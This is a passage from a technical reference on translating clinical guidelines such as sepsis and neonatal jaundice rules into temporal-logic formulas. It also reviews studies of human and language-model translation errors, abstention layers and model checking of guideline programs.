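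If the agent enters the suspicion of sepsis, its entry starts the clock. An agent that is slow to recognise sepsis could then give antibiotics late without violating the rule. It is safer to add a second rule with a trigger that the agent does not write, such as a nurse's screening score.

### Tying propositions to the record

Suspected sepsis has no laboratory definition. Prescott and colleagues want clinicians to diagnose it by overall clinical assessment, according to local practice, so the best data source is probably a structured field in which the clinician picks one of the four levels. Billing codes are a poor substitute, because coders usually assign them after discharge.

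The antibiotic deadline depends on how septic shock is defined. The guideline follows the Sepsis-3 consensus, whose criteria for septic shock include a need for vasopressors and a raised lactate despite fluids. In a recommendation about ambulances, however, the panel equates septic shock with sepsis plus hypotension (low blood pressure). Suppose a patient's pressure falls at 10:00 and a vasopressor is started at 11:10. The one-hour deadline is then 11:00 under the hypotension definition, but 12:10 at the earliest under Sepsis-3. The worked rule uses hypotension, which a hospital might code as two consecutive mean arterial pressures below 65 mmHg.

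"Antibiotic" can be represented by the start time recorded in the medication administration record for an infusion whose drug code is on an agreed list. Group J01 in the World Health Organization's drug classification, antibacterials for systemic use, could serve as a starting point for that list. J01 includes tablets, so the formula also needs a condition on the route of administration.

Turning a guideline sentence into a formula takes several kinds of expertise. In *Modeling clinical activities based on multi-perspective declarative process mining with openEHR's characteristic* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2020), three medical specialists, three informatics experts and a database engineer formalised five rules for treating ischaemic stroke, the type caused by a blocked artery. They started from the guideline documents, matched each medical event to data in the hospital's systems, and then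 added conditions on times and values. To help clinicians take part, the method sorted event data into clinical types such as "observation" and "action" instead of "string" and "integer", but clinicians still had to know the names of the variables in the log.

### Testing the formula on three patients

A clinician should judge each test trace before seeing the formula's verdict, to avoid being swayed by it. In all three traces below, onset is at 10:00.

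The first patient gets an antibiotic at 10:45. The formula G(onset → F[0,60min] antibiotic) is satisfied, and the clinician agrees.

The second patient gets an antibiotic from the ambulance crew at 09:40, and the emergency department records septic shock on arrival at 10:00. F looks only forwards, finds no dose between 10:00 and 11:00, and the formula is violated. The clinician sees exemplary care. Such cases may become more common, because the 2026 guideline newly suggests antibiotics in the ambulance for patients with probable or definite sepsis and hypotension who would otherwise wait over an hour for a hospital assessment. Looking back as well repairs the rule:

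G(onset → (O[0,3h] antibiotic ∨ F[0,60min] antibiotic)).

The three-hour window is an example, since the guideline gives no figure. One hour would be too short, because a crew may give the drug at the start of a long journey. A day would be too long, because yesterday's dose for a bladder infection would then count as treatment for septic shock. Even with three hours, a drug that was already failing can satisfy the formula, so the proposition also needs to require that the earlier drug was broad enough.

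The third patient moves to another hospital at 10:30 without having had an antibiotic, and the record ends there. Under finite-trace semantics an unmet "eventually" is false, so both formulas are violated. The clinician cannot say whether the care was late, because half an hour was left before the deadline. The physiotherapy rule avoided this false alarm by allowing a transfer in place of the treatment, but here that would let an agent meet its obligation by sending the patient away untreated at 59 minutes. A better solution is to have the checker return "undecided" when a record ends before the deadline, and to pass the obligation, still due at 11:00, to the receiving hospital. If the transfer happens at 11:15 with no antibiotic given, the verdict is still a violation.

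Death and refusal do end the obligation. Let "declined" be true when a clinician records that the patient refuses treatment or is to receive comfort care only. The rule becomes

G((onset ∧ ¬O declined) → (O[0,3h] antibiotic ∨ F[0,60min](antibiotic ∨ declined ∨ died))).

| Trace | First formula, triggered by onset | Final formula, "undecided" allowed | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic 45 minutes after onset | satisfied | satisfied | on time |
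| Antibiotic 20 minutes before onset | violated | satisfied | on time |
| Transfer at 30 minutes, no antibiotic | violated | undecided | too early to say |

Three traces are too few to trust the formula. Near misses are especially useful as further tests, such as a dose given at 61 minutes, an order that nobody carried out, or a patient who is treated on time but stays in shock all day.

### Patterns that authors can reuse

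Most clinical rules follow one of a few patterns. In the late 1990s Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected common specification patterns from industrial and academic examples, so that people writing specifications could fill in a template. Declare, a language that Maja Pesic and Wil van der Aalst designed for describing work processes, applies the same idea to event logs. Each of its templates has a name, a diagram and an LTL formula, and an analyst can work with the diagram alone. Declare allows anything that the rules do not forbid, which suits medicine better than a fixed flowchart.

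The formulas in the table come from Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti's *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015), except the one for absence, which is standard. The example on thrombolysis (treatment with a clot-dissolving drug) comes from Xu and colleagues. The other examples are based on recommendations in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026).

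| Pattern | Formula | Clinical instance |
|---|---|---|
| Response | G(a → F b) | once the laboratory has identified the organism and the drugs that work on it (a), narrow the treatment (b) |
| Precedence | G(b → O a) | take a blood culture (a) before giving an antibiotic (b) |
| Absence | G ¬a | never use a starch solution (a) for resuscitation |
| Responded existence | G(a → (O b ∨ F b)) | give an antibiotic (b) before or after the onset of septic shock (a) |
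| Alternate response | G(a → X(¬a U b)) | after each large dose of fluid (a), reassess the patient (b) before the next |
| Not precedence | G(b → ¬O a) | no thrombolysis (b) after heparin (a), with O limited to 24 hours |

The panel says only that cultures should "ideally" come before antibiotics. Software that strictly enforced this order could delay an urgent antibiotic while staff struggled to draw blood.

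Burattin and colleagues extend the templates with a time window and conditions on the trigger's data and on how the two events are linked. Their version of responded existence applies the same window backwards and forwards, so it doesn't quite fit the sepsis rule, which allows three hours back and one hour forward. Their windows also exclude the upper endpoint, so a dose at exactly 60 minutes satisfies the sepsis formula above but would fail theirs. Where nurses chart to the minute, some doses will be recorded at exactly 60 minutes.

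Templates make the syntax easier, but an author can still pick the wrong one. For the rule that thrombolysis should start within 60 minutes of arrival, Xu and colleagues used the precedence template, which amounts to G(thrombolysis → O[0,60min] admitted). This formula detects late thrombolysis but misses patients who should have received it and never did, because it only tests cases where thrombolysis occurs. They could not have found this gap from their data, since all 358 patients had received thrombolysis.

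Their heparin rule has a different fault. One of its two versions uses precedence with a gap of more than 24 hours. Read literally, this requires every patient who gets thrombolysis to have had heparin more than a day earlier. The other version forbids the two drugs in the same record, so heparin given days after thrombolysis would also count as a breach. "Not precedence" with a 24-hour limit would express the intended rule, that heparin must not be given in the 24 hours before thrombolysis. Their published blood-pressure rule also names an antipyretic (fever medicine) where they presumably meant thrombolysis.

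Reference tables can contain mistakes like these too. Dukes (2022), in *Stakeholder utility measures for declarative processes and their use in process comparisons*, lists ¬(F a ⇔ F b) for two events that cannot both occur. This formula is true only when exactly one of them occurs, so a patient who received neither of two interacting drugs would violate it. The correct formula is ¬(F a ∧ F b).

### Formulas that are true because nothing happened

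A patient who never triggers the septic shock rule satisfies it, as with the earlier rule on suspected sepsis. Logicians call the formula vacuously true in such cases. The verdict is correct for each patient but can make a summary badly misleading. If 50 of 1,000 patients go into septic shock and 20 of those get their antibiotic late, 98% of all traces satisfy the formula, but only 60% of the traces from patients with septic shock do.

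Declare checkers deal with this by counting activations, the events that create an obligation. In Burattin and colleagues' example, the trace a, b, a, c activates the response rule G(a → F b) twice. The first activation is a fulfilment and the second is a violation. A trace with no a has no activations, so a checker can report the rule as not applicable instead of satisfied.

Counting activations also exposes faulty grounding. If the hospital's software starts using a new code for hypotension and nobody updates the proposition, the trigger stops firing and compliance rises to 100%. The verdicts would look normal, but the count would drop to zero on a ward that normally sees several cases of septic shock a week.

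### "Until" and "before"

The precedence template, or its equivalent (¬antibiotic) W culture, correctly expresses "Take a culture before the antibiotic." People may be tempted to write culture U antibiotic instead, but in LTL this requires "culture" to be true at every entry up to the antibiotic. That formula fails on the sepsis trace from the start of this reference, even though the culture came first, because neither proposition is true at the first entry, the suspicion of sepsis.

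"Give oxygen until saturation recovers" suggests that the oxygen then stops. The formula oxygen U recovered does not require this, so it still holds if the patient stays on oxygen for another three days. If stopping is part of the rule, the formula must include it, for example as oxygen U (recovered ∧ ¬oxygen).

### What studies of human error found

These mistakes are common among people who know the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of surveys with 158 students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The questions were about very simple systems, mostly a panel with three coloured lights. In the last three rounds, participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English and translated English sentences into formulas.

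| Round | Participants | Wrong when putting LTL into English | Wrong when putting English into LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 | 11 students | 24% | 47% |

People did worst at writing formulas, which is the task rule authors face. The most common error was leaving out the G. Without it, the sepsis rule becomes onset → F[0,60min] antibiotic, which applies only to the first entry of the trace, usually the patient's registration. Hardly any patients are already in recorded septic shock at that point, so the formula would be true for nearly every patient, treated or not.

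When reading formulas, many participants forgot that the second part of an "until" has to happen. Others assumed that the first part has to stop when the second begins, as in the oxygen example.

Another error concerned "exactly once". Several researchers wrote the equivalent of F(red ∧ X G ¬red) for a light that comes on in exactly one state. They seem to have read F as picking out the first red state, but any red state will do, including the last of many. A rule for a single loading dose (a large first dose) written this way would pass a patient who had three. On a finite trace it would also reject a correct single dose at the very last entry, where X is false. A version that works uses the weak next operator, written here as Xw:

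(¬loading) U (loading ∧ Xw G ¬loading).

Greenman and colleagues mistakenly call G(red) U ¬red unsatisfiable. It is true whenever the light is off at the start, because an "until" formula holds immediately if its second part is true. Someone might write the same formula for a drug infusion to mean "it runs until it stops", but it would be true only if the infusion was not running at the first entry.

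A follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, covered finite traces, the kind that hospital records provide. Its participants included people at a research symposium on these logics, and about a third of that group's formulas were wrong, though some of the group were short of time and nobody had the usual software to help. Neither study tested clinicians, guideline text or rules with time limits. But guideline rules are longer than sentences about coloured lights, so it would be surprising if they were easier to formalize.

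The follow-up also gives some support for testing with traces. The symposium group got only 8% of questions about whether a trace satisfied a formula wrong. Two classes of students who had studied finite-trace logic got 2% and 3% of these questions wrong, compared with 21% and 25% of the formulas they wrote. Beginners got 20% to 27% of the trace questions wrong. Clinicians can do this part of the work, because they don't need to know logic to judge whether a course of care was acceptable.

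### Catching errors before the rule is used

Software can find some faults in a guideline without patient data. Yousef Sanati and Asadi (2020), in *Satisfiability Checking of Clinical Practice Guidelines Using an Analyzer*, built a tool that checks whether any course of care could satisfy a guideline's formula. They tried it on a guideline for HIV and found it consistent. When they added a contradictory instruction, the tool marked the conflicting steps.

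They conclude that the HIV guideline can be used for patients. This is too strong, because a consistent rule can still be medically wrong. In one of their examples, the tool rejects a plan to take the HIV drug Kaletra for 100 days and the antibiotic rifampin for 30 days over the same interval, because the lengths differ. With equal lengths the plan would pass, even though rifampin lowers the level of Kaletra so much that the two should not be combined.

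Listing the sequences of events that a set of rules allows can reveal a missing obligation. Dukes formalises a family's rules for a child's evening, such as tidying the table before starting a jigsaw and watching the bedtime show before getting ready for bed. If each activity happens at most once, 16 sequences obey all the rules, but in eight of them the child never gets ready for bed, because the parents took that requirement for granted and left it out. A clinician who looked through a similar list for the sepsis rules might notice that they allow a patient to have cultures, fluids and antibiotics without anyone looking at the culture result.

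Training may also help. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor built from the catalogue of errors. A hospital could more easily have a second person translate each formula, whether drafted by a colleague or a language model, back into English without seeing the guideline. If the outer G is missing from the sepsis rule, an accurate translation would begin "if the patient is in septic shock at the first entry", and most clinicians would notice the mistake.

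## Translating guidelines with language models

Seven specialists worked on the five stroke rules described earlier, and a full guideline can contain a hundred recommendations or more. Several groups have therefore tried using language models to translate guidelines. In medicine, the models have mostly produced decision trees and program code, which can recommend a next step but keep little information about when it must happen. General-purpose translators produce temporal logic, but their developers have tested them on text from other fields.

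### From document to rules

The usual pipeline has six steps: split the document, extract the recommendations, name the variables, build the rules, run automatic checks and have experts review the result. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the first five. A language model extracts the population, condition, action, exceptions and evidence grade from each passage. Each recommendation then becomes a decision tree whose branches test variables such as age or kidney function. A model checks that every condition is clear, that every branch ends in an output and that the source supports every variable. Finally, MedGuideX compiles the tree into a Python function and runs it on sample inputs.

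Errors can enter at every step. Splitting the document can separate a recommendation from a definition it depends on, so a rule about septic shock might reach the model without the criteria for shock. During extraction, Shen and colleagues discard anything that does not fit the form "if this condition, then this action". The automatic checks catch missing branches and code that crashes, but a wrong threshold can pass if it appears in both the tree and the function.

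Shen and colleagues used the functions to generate practice questions for a medical language model, whose average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.8%. Physicians compared the trained model's reasoning with GPT-5's but did not rate the trees. The gain suggests that the functions contain useful medical logic, but it is weak evidence that they match the guidelines.

### What clinicians found in the translated rules

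In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (August 2026), Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate the diagnostic parts of NICE's pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines into answer set programming, a language in which a solver derives conclusions from rules and a list of facts. NICE issues guidelines for England and Wales. The model first listed the medical terms, then defined predicates such as "have" and "offer", and finally wrote the rules. Its prompts included six worked examples. Clinicians then rated the rules directly.

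The model wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original recommendation and judged most of the pancreatic translations correct, but only 54.8% of the lung ones. The rest were incomplete, wrong or missing, although every rule the model wrote was syntactically valid. All six worked examples came from the pancreatic guideline, so the lung figure better indicates how the method would do on a new document. Asking for the rules in a single step did about as well on lung cancer, at 58.2%.

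Most errors were omitted details. The predicates often had too few arguments, so a rule might call for surveillance without naming the disease, or omit the word "urgent". Invented content was rare. The one case in the pancreatic rules was a "pancreatic protocol CT" where the guideline said only "CT".

Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient vignettes written by oncologists. Of the program's recommendations, 89.4% were correct, and it made 76.6% of the recommendations it should have made, giving an F1 score of 82.5%. Most of the errors occurred when the model turned the vignettes into facts and left out findings or added extra ones. The vignettes triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest were not tested.

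### Letting a model or a program apply the rules

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, January 2026) used a language model both to translate and to apply three guidelines, on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer. The model first turned each guideline into a decision tree. GPT-4o then worked through the tree by answering yes/no questions about the patient. When the researchers checked the trees by hand, they found that the model had sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis needs, and had extracted time criteria less precisely than clinical ones.

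They corrected the trees and had another model write 323 vignettes from them, so the scores measure how well GPT-4o followed the trees, not how well the trees matched the guidelines. GPT-4o missed no patient who needed a referral, and its F1 scores for that decision ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. However, a program that referred everyone would have scored about as well, because most patients needed a referral. It would have scored 1.00 for back pain, where all 99 patients needed one, and 0.97 for the prostate cases, where 91 of 96 did. For headache, it would have scored 0.87 against GPT-4o's 0.90, and GPT-4o referred more than 20 of the 30 headache patients who did not need a referral.

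Choosing the right pathway was harder, with F1 scores of 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. In the back-pain cases, the main difficulty was timing, as GPT-4o sometimes confused a first episode within 12 weeks with pain that had not improved after one to six weeks.

An ordinary program can apply the rules instead of a language model. In October, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*. The researchers drafted the rule code with help from GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then tested, reviewed and froze it. In one experiment, the program and a small language model received the same structured facts about lung cancer patients, including disease stage, and each chose among nine treatment scenarios.

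| Who chose the scenario | Agreement with the clinicians' plans |
|---|---|
| Model, given only the list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model, also given the guideline's entry rules word for word | 59.5% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% |
| Program | 79.9% |

Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the gap may be much smaller for today's strongest models. When it reasoned step by step, even the small model chose the right broad group of scenarios as often as the program did (94.2%). A program also always reaches the same decision by the same path when given the same facts, an advantage that better models may not remove.

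The program still needs accurate facts. In another test, its agreement with the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when it received a free-text summary and a stage the model had guessed instead of structured data. Temporal formulas also depend on accurate grounding.

### What happens to time

None of these four projects produces temporal logic.

| Study | Output | What applies it | What happens to time |
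|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | answer set rules | a solver | "within 2 weeks" becomes the label "urgent" |
| Deng and colleagues | decision tree | GPT-4o | durations become yes/no questions |
| Shen and colleagues | decision tree, then Python function | Python | only times supplied as inputs survive |
| Lu and colleagues | rule code with a decision graph | a program | only times supplied as inputs survive |

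In the NICE study's prompt, the rule in one of the six worked examples leaves out a deadline. The guideline recommends considering an urgent CT scan, to be done within two weeks, for certain people aged 60 and over, but the rule given as the correct answer replaces the two weeks with "urgent" and changes "60 and over" to "over 60". In the sample review sheet that Gupta and colleagues print, the guideline text also lacks the two-week limit, so a clinician comparing it with the rule could not have noticed the loss. MTL could keep the limit as G(urgent_ct_ordered → F[0,14d] ct_done).

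The translations also lose the order of steps. NICE recommends a pancreatic protocol CT before draining the bile duct, but Claude consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action. Even if it had, the order would have been hard to check in the rule language as used here, because it treats a scan as already offered as soon as the program recommends it, and the solver returns its conclusions as an unordered set. One step can depend on another, but the program cannot detect that a patient had the drainage before the scan.

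A decision tree has a similar limit, because it maps a patient's state at one moment to an action. For a patient in septic shock, it returns "give an antibiotic" whether the shock began five minutes or five hours ago. A developer can add the elapsed time as an input, but something outside the tree then has to record when the shock began and whether anyone gave the drug.

Missing data cause a further problem. The solver in the NICE study treats unlisted facts as false, so a patient whose notes don't mention jaundice is treated as not having it. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each condition one of four values: supported, contradicted, both or unknown. Its rules also lack temporal operators, and record time only as an attribute of a fact.

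In *CodeClinic* (2026), a language model writes specifications from medical literature. These specifications keep time windows, such as the 48 hours within which a rise in creatinine counts as acute kidney injury. That window only defines the condition, so a deadline for treating it would need a separate rule.

### When a translator should abstain

General translators such as *ReasonSTL* (2026) draft temporal formulas from plain sentences. Most translators return a formula for every input, even in doubtful cases. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) adds a layer that accepts or withholds the translator's formula.

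The layer calculates a suspicion score between 0 and 1 by averaging the results of two checks. In the first, one model translates the formula back into English, and another judges how well the result matches the original sentence in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. In the second, the translator translates the original sentence five times, and software counts how many of the formulas are equivalent.

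Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns such a score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. In its standard form, it returns a set of candidates that contains the right answer with, say, 90% probability. A checker needs a single formula, so Wang and colleagues use a variant that limits how often the layer accepts a wrong one. They run the translator on n calibration sentences whose correct formulas are known, and choose the highest score threshold for which

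(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error budget. With 200 calibration sentences and a budget of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong formulas. If no threshold meets the condition, the layer withholds everything.

The layer guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of all incoming sentences will produce a formula that is both accepted and wrong. The share of errors among accepted formulas can be much higher. With α set to 10%, the layer accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's STL formulas. For a guideline of 100 sentences, that would mean about 35 accepted formulas, and the guarantee allows 10 of them to be wrong. For LTL, the layer withheld every formula at the same α.

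Acceptance was low partly because GPT-5.2 got 48% of the STL sentences wrong. Some of these errors may not be real misreadings, since the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas. A small model trained for the benchmark gets only about 2% wrong, which suggests that the benchmark's conventions matter a good deal.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration sentences and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and that swapping them would not change the statistics. A hospital that calibrates on sepsis and stroke rules and then translates a cancer guideline breaks this assumption. The new sentences may have longer exceptions or unfamiliar terms, so a low suspicion score may not mean what it did during calibration.

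Wang and colleagues tested a milder shift, between simpler and more complex sentences from one benchmark. With the error limit set at 10%, the error rate reached 15.1% when they calibrated on the most complex sentences and tested on moderately complex ones. Two of the three tests without a shift also exceeded the limit, at 12.5% and 13.7%. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with a single set can exceed the limit.

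A filter is meant to catch unfamiliar sentences before translation by comparing their embeddings (numerical representations of text) with those of known sentences. It lowered the error rate in most of the shifted tests but left the 15.1% unchanged. On a new guideline, it could miss a sentence that looks familiar but contains a term the guideline defines differently.

The remedy is to calibrate on formulas that experts have written for similar guidelines. By the formula above, a 1% budget requires at least 99 of them, even if the layer accepts no wrong formula during calibration.

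### No score yet for clinical temporal formulas

No published study appears to have scored temporal formulas translated from clinical guidelines against expert-written ones. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies published up to 2025, 26 of them on encoding guidelines for computers. None of the listed studies used a language model to translate a guideline into temporal logic, though the review did not cover preprints. The closest work may be a study, cited in *ClarifySTL* (2026), that maps descriptions of surgical-robot procedures to LTL templates.

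Such a study would need careful scoring. General benchmarks usually count a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expert's. *LTLGuard* (2026) points out that one of these benchmarks rejects any other plausible reading of an ambiguous sentence. Two experts could easily write different formulas for a recommendation such as "immediately, ideally within 1 hr", so the study should first measure how often experts agree.

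### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

A parser can check whether a formula is grammatical, but not whether it matches the guideline. A translator could write the bile duct recommendation as G(drained → O ct), which requires a scan before any drainage. It could also write F(ct ∧ F drained), which is also well-formed LTL but requires every patient to have a scan and then a drainage, including patients who need neither.

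Back-translation can expose such errors. In *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), von Dincklage, Bublitz and colleagues used it for ten German quality indicators that they had coded by hand. A data specialist who had not seen the originals translated the code back into a restricted language of medical concepts, numbers and the words AND, OR and NOT. Nine clinicians from six university hospitals then reviewed the result. The restriction matters because free English can hide a mistake; either bile duct formula might come back as "the CT comes before the drainage".

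Even careful review can miss a changed boundary. In the tables published by von Dincklage and colleagues, the original nutrition indicator includes patients with a body mass index of exactly 30, but the back-translation excludes them. Automatic back-translation is much less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' STL tests, it rated a wrong formula more suspicious than a correct one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the repeated translations raised this to 71%.

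Example traces avoid the ambiguity of English. A patient who has the scan and never needs drainage satisfies the first bile duct formula and violates the second, and a clinician can immediately tell which verdict is right. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses software that similarly helps people who don't know the logic by drawing a formula as a timeline. However, traces reveal only the errors that somebody thought to test. They should also come from the guideline or from real cases. If a model writes them from its own formula, the test becomes circular, much as with the CPGPrompt vignettes.

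Independent double encoding helps find the traces worth testing. Two authors formalise the same sentence separately, and software checks whether their formulas are equivalent. For LTL this check is always possible, and when the formulas are not equivalent, the software can produce a trace that satisfies one but not the other. A clinician then has to judge only that trace.

Double encoding misses any error that both authors make, so asking the same model twice is a poor substitute for using two different authors. GPT-5.2's translations of an STL sentence were still wrong in 37.5% of the cases where all five agreed. If a clinician and a logician wrote one encoding together and a language model wrote the other, the two encodings would probably have less similar mistakes, at a lower cost than using two human teams.

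An agent being checked against a guideline should not be able to change the translation, whoever produces it. In the ward-robot design of Franchini and colleagues, translation happens before the robot starts work, and the robot can evaluate its specifications but cannot write or modify them.

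## Checking guideline models and treatment policies before use

Pre-use checks work on a model of what could happen rather than on a patient's trace. In medicine, researchers have mostly applied them to guidelines rewritten as programs and, more recently, to learned dosing policies.

### Searching every path

A model checker needs a finite set of states, the possible moves between them and a formula. Suppose a hospital drafts a workflow for a sepsis agent with four states: waiting, shock, culture taken and antibiotic given. From "waiting", the workflow can stay there or move to "culture taken" or "shock". "Culture taken" leads to "antibiotic given", and so does "shock", because someone added a shortcut for emergencies. The formula to check is (¬antibiotic) W culture, meaning no antibiotic before a culture.

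The checker first turns the negation of the formula into an automaton, which reads a path step by step and signals a violation if an antibiotic comes before a culture. Its three states are no culture yet, culture seen, and violated. The checker then runs the workflow and the automaton side by side and records every combination of their states that it reaches. A patient can wait for any number of steps, so there are infinitely many paths, but there are at most 4 × 3 = 12 combinations, and the checker has to visit each only once. Here it reaches five, one of which is a violation, and it returns the path that led there (waiting, shock, antibiotic) as a counterexample. If it had visited every reachable combination without finding a violation, the rule would hold on every path.

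A clinician then has to decide whether the workflow or the formula is wrong. Here it may well be the formula, because the sepsis panel says only that cultures should "ideally" come first.

A formula that requires something to happen, such as F antibiotic, is false only on a path where it never happens. In a finite model, an endless path has to repeat some state, so the checker looks for a loop that the patient can reach and stay in without getting an antibiotic. In this workflow, it finds one where the patient stays in "waiting" forever.

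The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states a model can have. Each yes/no fact can double it, so 20 facts allow about a million states and 40 allow about a trillion. Checkers store large sets of states in compressed form, but developers usually also have to leave details out of the model.

A theorem prover starts from logical statements that describe the system and applies rules of inference until it has derived the formula. Because it doesn't list states, it can handle clock times and measurements that have no largest value. With an interactive prover, a specialist guides the proof, for example by supplying an intermediate claim. This is slow, and a failed attempt does not show whether the formula is false or the specialist missed a step. In *Protocure*, Balser, Coltell and colleagues describe interactive proving as often the only way to tackle hard properties, whereas model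 checkers handle a narrower class of properties without human help.

### Guidelines written as programs

Protocure was a European research project of the early 2000s that applied program verification to published guidelines, on the grounds that a guideline, like a program, is a set of instructions for given circumstances. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2005) reports on two of them, an American guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns and a Dutch guideline for general practitioners on type 2 diabetes. Babies with jaundice have too much bilirubin, a yellow pigment that can harm the nervous system at high levels, and phototherapy (treatment with light) lowers it.

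The team first rewrote both guidelines in Asbru, which represents care as a hierarchy of plans. A plan can have conditions for starting, aborting and completing it, and a body of smaller plans that run in sequence, in parallel or in any order. It can also include an intention, such as reaching a normal bilirubin level. Authors can give most of these elements an earliest and latest start, an earliest and latest finish, a shortest and longest duration, and an event from which to count these times.

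The ten-page jaundice guideline became about 40 plans. The plan for intensive phototherapy can start when bilirubin is in the band that calls for intensive treatment or when normal phototherapy has failed. It aborts if bilirubin has not fallen after four hours.

Rewriting the guidelines exposed many faults before anyone tried to prove anything.

| Guideline | Ambiguities | Gaps | Inconsistencies | Redundancies |
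|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the faults were missing information. For example, the jaundice guideline lists a "rapid" rise in bilirubin as a factor to consider without defining "rapid". The guideline also has inconsistencies. For instance, it is meant for healthy newborns and excludes babies with jaundice in the first 24 hours from that group, but it recommends a bilirubin test for those babies.

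Three medical experts then reviewed a selection of the problems. They considered most of those in the jaundice guideline clinically minor, although one expert saw some as signs of careless design. They considered about half of the diabetes problems very serious, and one extremely serious. The finding doesn't depend on Asbru, because anyone writing MTL formulas from the same text would also encounter many of these faults.

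### What the proofs covered

The team next translated the Asbru plans into programs for KIV, an interactive theorem prover, and tried to prove several properties. One property, an intention of the intensive phototherapy plan, was that bilirubin must have fallen by at least 1 mg/dl once the plan has been active for four to six hours. Early proof attempts exposed mistakes in the formula for this property. After the team corrected them, KIV automatically found a proof of more than a thousand steps.

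Ten Teije and colleagues point out that this property was fairly easy to prove because one of the phototherapy plan's abort conditions enforces it. If bilirubin does not fall, the plan aborts and the intention no longer applies. The proof would therefore hold even if light had no effect on bilirubin. It establishes only that the program does not continue a failing treatment, which is still useful to know.

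Another property came from a quality indicator written by a different medical committee, which allows no more than one bilirubin test after phototherapy ends. In LTL it could read

G(phototherapy_stopped → ¬F(measured ∧ X F measured)).

The proof attempt failed and produced a counterexample in which a baby has phototherapy once and then stays under observation for more than 24 hours. Under another part of the guideline, bilirubin is measured again every 12 to 24 hours, so the baby has two tests. KIV could prove the indicator only after the team assumed that bilirubin is normal when phototherapy stops, that it stays normal, and that observation lasts less than a day. The medical experts agreed that these assumptions describe most newborns.

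The guideline thus meets the indicator for the usual patient, as defined by the assumptions. For other babies, the guideline may not be at fault. A second test may be sensible during a long observation, in which case the committee should relax its indicator. The formalisation and proofs together took more than a person-year, though ten Teije and colleagues expected later projects to need less.

### The same guideline in a model checker

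In the follow-up project, *Verification of Medical Guidelines by Model Checking* (Bäumler, Balser and colleagues, 2006) checked the jaundice plans automatically with the SMV model checker. The team removed clock times and past measurements, which would have made the model infinite. They replaced each timed condition, such as "bilirubin has fallen four to six hours after the start", with a value that could switch between true and false at random. They also let the baby's health change in any way.

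This simplified model includes every path, or sequence of events, that the timed model allows, plus some that could never happen. A rule that holds on all paths of the simplified model therefore also holds on all paths of the timed model. A violation may be a false alarm, because the path that breaks the rule may be one of the impossible ones, so a person has to examine each counterexample.

Most of the properties tested whether the plans worked as programs. For each plan, the team checked a CTL formula such as

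AG(¬inactive → AF(completed ∨ rejected ∨ aborted)),

which means that a plan, once under consideration, always comes to an end. They also wanted to know whether each plan could ever run. For this they checked AG ¬activated, which says that the plan never runs, and hoped that it would fail. A realistic counterexample then showed a case in which the plan did run.

SMV checked about 360 structural and 40 medical properties in three and a half hours. One of the medical properties, the phototherapy intention that KIV had proved, failed in SMV. In the counterexample, the plan keeps running even though bilirubin does not fall between four and six hours after the start. Bäumler and colleagues attribute this to an abort condition that was too weak.

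The paper's Asbru plan shows one way a failing treatment can continue. A baby whose normal phototherapy failed can start intensive phototherapy with bilirubin still in the lower band. The condition that stops a failing treatment applies only in the upper band. Another condition stops the plan for babies outside the upper band, but exempts those whose normal phototherapy failed. Neither condition applies to this baby, so intensive phototherapy continues even if it has no effect.

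The KIV program that ten Teije and colleagues print lacks the exception. Its plan stops whenever bilirubin is outside the upper band, so a baby who starts in the lower band would lose the treatment immediately, and the intention cannot fail once the plan has stopped. This probably explains why the intention passed in one tool and failed in the other. If so, both verdicts were correct for their models, but the proved program was arguably worse for these babies. A hospital told only that the intention "was proved" would not know this.

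### Adding the physician to the model

Both versions of the jaundice guideline omitted the people who carry it out. Anselma, Bottrighi and colleagues (2015) included such people in *A Hybrid Approach to the Verification of Computer Interpretable Guidelines*, which connects GLARE, an Italian system for computer-interpretable guidelines, to the model checker SPIN. Their model has four processes that exchange messages: the guideline, the patient database, the physician, and an outside world that supplies new test results and reports whether actions succeeded.

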